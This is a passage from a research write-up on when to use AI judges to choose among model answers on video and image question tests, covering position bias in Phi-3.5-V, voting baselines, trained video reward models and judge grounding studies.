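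Phi-3.5-V's drift towards A came from replies in which it gave only a letter, without the "Answer:" that the prompt asked for. With 48 frames, the model chose A 13.8 points too often in these replies, but showed no significant preference for A when it used the requested format. Question difficulty alone does not explain the bias, because with 16 frames both kinds of reply were right about 70% of the time and only the letter-only replies favoured A. A program that discards replies in the wrong format could therefore hide the bias.

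Stronger judges still chose the last option slightly too rarely. Judges underused it in 21 of 22 combinations of judge and test, including those with GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark.

The option labels always appeared in alphabetical order, so the results cannot show whether Phi-3.5-V preferred early positions or early letters. Testing this would require shuffling the labels separately from the positions, since reordering the options would not help if the first one were always labelled A.

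### What to report and when to use a judge

The researchers recommend reporting both the margin over the vote and the selection increment, with strict scoring as a further check. They warn against using the increment to measure a judge's quality, because Phi-3.5-V would then rank above every stronger judge in the first table.

They also suggest three steps for deciding whether to use a judge, based on a sample of questions with known answers:

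1. If the vote is already near its ceiling, use the vote.
2. If it is not, try a judge that is clearly stronger than the answering model and comes from a different family.
3. If that judge does not beat the vote, use either the vote or the judge's own answers, whichever is more accurate.

The vote needs no extra model calls once the samples exist, and measuring how accurately the judge answers the questions itself takes one more call per question. That measurement is worth making even when the judge beats the vote. Muse Spark passed the second step easily on TempCompass, but the researchers point out that having it answer the questions directly would have been more accurate and cheaper.

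### Other comparisons on video

Majority voting is an unreliable baseline on some video questions. *Perception First* (Alavi, 2026) tested it on ImplicitQA, a multiple-choice test whose answers are never directly visible and must be inferred. Voting over five samples lowered a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 1.7 percentage points but raised a 32-billion-parameter model's by 2.6. A vote returns the answer a model gives most often, and the smaller model's most frequent answer was more often wrong.

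Majority-vote scores can also vary a good deal for one model. On the 172 questions of the final ImplicitQA test, Alavi's vote over five samples from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 81.2%. Saluru's vote over three runs of the same model with different settings scored 77.4% on the same questions, lower than a single run at 78.5% (*Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering*, 2026). The two votes differ by six or seven questions, which is more than many judges gain.

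Saluru used a second model to solve questions instead of choosing between answers. When three Gemini runs disagreed, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 answered the question without seeing Gemini's answers. The runs disagreed on 207 of 1,001 questions. Using Claude's answers for these raised accuracy to 68.4%, from 67.0% for the best Gemini run. In terms of the equation above, all of this gain comes from solving. Claude alone might have done as well or better on all 1,001 questions, but Saluru ran it only on the 207.

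Training can improve a video judge, as it did for still images. In *Video Understanding Reward Modeling*, Wei, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained two judges based on Qwen3-VL-8B to prefer right answers to wrong ones. On Video-Holmes questions where the eight candidates included both, a single answer was right 44.7% of the time. VideoGRM, which reasons before choosing, reached 54.8%, and VideoDRM, which gives each answer a numerical score, reached 63.5%. Both beat the majority vote, though only modestly on VideoMME, a more general test. Their training data included about 4,000 pairs of answers to questions from Video-Holmes's own training set. Some of the gain may also come from a better ability to answer the questions, because a version trained only on video pairs improved by 6.6 points when answering Video-Holmes questions directly.

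Wei and colleagues also measured how often judges picked the right answer from 2,100 discordant pairs of similar length. Each judge saw every pair eight times in random order and succeeded if it chose the right answer more often than the wrong one. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 62.9% of the pairs and VideoDRM on 63.8%, both below the two-thirds threshold in the first section's example. A four-four tie counted as wrong, so the judges' true q may be slightly higher, and a judge that tossed a coin each time would score 36%, not 50%. Flex-Judge, a judge trained only on text, scored 37.3%.

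### Two written answers about one image

With two written answers, there is no majority to compare the judge with, so the better answering model takes the place of the vote. Let s be the judge's accuracy when it answers alone. In the notation of the first section, the two measures become

margin over model A = b + q(a + c) − (a + b)

selection increment = b + q(a + c) − s.

In that section's example, A is right 60% of the time, and selection by a judge with a q of 0.6 is right 58% of the time. If this judge scores only 35% when answering alone, its selection increment is 23 points, but always using A's answers would still be more accurate. If the judge scores 75% alone, it should answer the question itself, because even a perfect choice between the two candidates would be right only 70% of the time. The crop disease study did not make this comparison for GPT-5.

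Strict scoring is unnecessary if the judge can return only the label of one of the two answers. The judge can still work out its own answer and pick the closest candidate, so its accuracy when answering alone remains a useful control. That accuracy is harder to measure with written answers, because another model or a person has to grade them.

The 87% boundary comes from votes over eight multiple-choice answers, so it does not apply to a choice between two written answers. A weak judge also gets less help from two candidates than from eight, because two do not show which answer most of the samples support. The drift towards A on EgoSchema concerns the options in a question, not the order of two written answers. A program can test whether that order matters by swapping the answers.

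Weng and Huang (2026), in *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead*, come closer to this case because their candidates are short written answers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote five answers to each of 400 questions about videos, and each judge scored them one at a time. The first answer was right 44.0% of the time. Choosing the highest-scoring answer raised this to about 53% with the best judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, while a perfect judge would have reached about 72%. Qwen3-VL-32B is newer and much larger than the model that wrote the candidates, and the comparison includes neither a vote nor the judges' own answers, so the nine-point gain could come from choosing between the answers, solving the questions, or both.

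The same experiment shows that a judge should be tested on the kinds of errors it will be used to catch. Weng and Huang first compared judges on pairs in which the wrong statement denied that an event in the video had happened. InternVL3.5-38B did best, at 82%, but it scored 67% without the video, so it could reject most denials without seeing the event. When the wrong statement instead described the event but changed a detail, such as whether some jars were fully visible or partly hidden, the model's accuracy was only 54%. Of 100 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B that they checked by hand, 73 had wrong details and only 3 denied the event. Although InternVL3.5-38B had done best on the first test, using it as the judge gained only four to five points over taking the first answer, about half the gain from Qwen3-VL-32B.

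Written answers also reveal overly generous judging, which multiple-choice answers can hide. In *Is Your Video Language Model a Reliable Judge?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) had older video models rate free-text answers from 1 to 5. Video-LLaVA gave nearly every answering model an average rating close to 4, including one that text-only models with access to reference answers rated below 2. A judge this generous will often give a right and a wrong answer the same score. Adding such judges to a panel did not reliably improve the panel's ratings, even though the much stronger GPT-4o made the final decision.

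A high score on video questions does not prove that a judge follows what happens in the video. In *Accuracy Without Grounding*, Lee (2026) tested 20 models on MVBench, a multiple-choice video test, and compared their accuracy when shown the original videos with their accuracy when shown black screens. For 16 open models, frame order added almost nothing to accuracy, and most of the benefit came from seeing several different frames. This is mildly encouraging for judging answers about a single photograph, because it suggests that video results depend more on recognising what is in an image than on following events over time.
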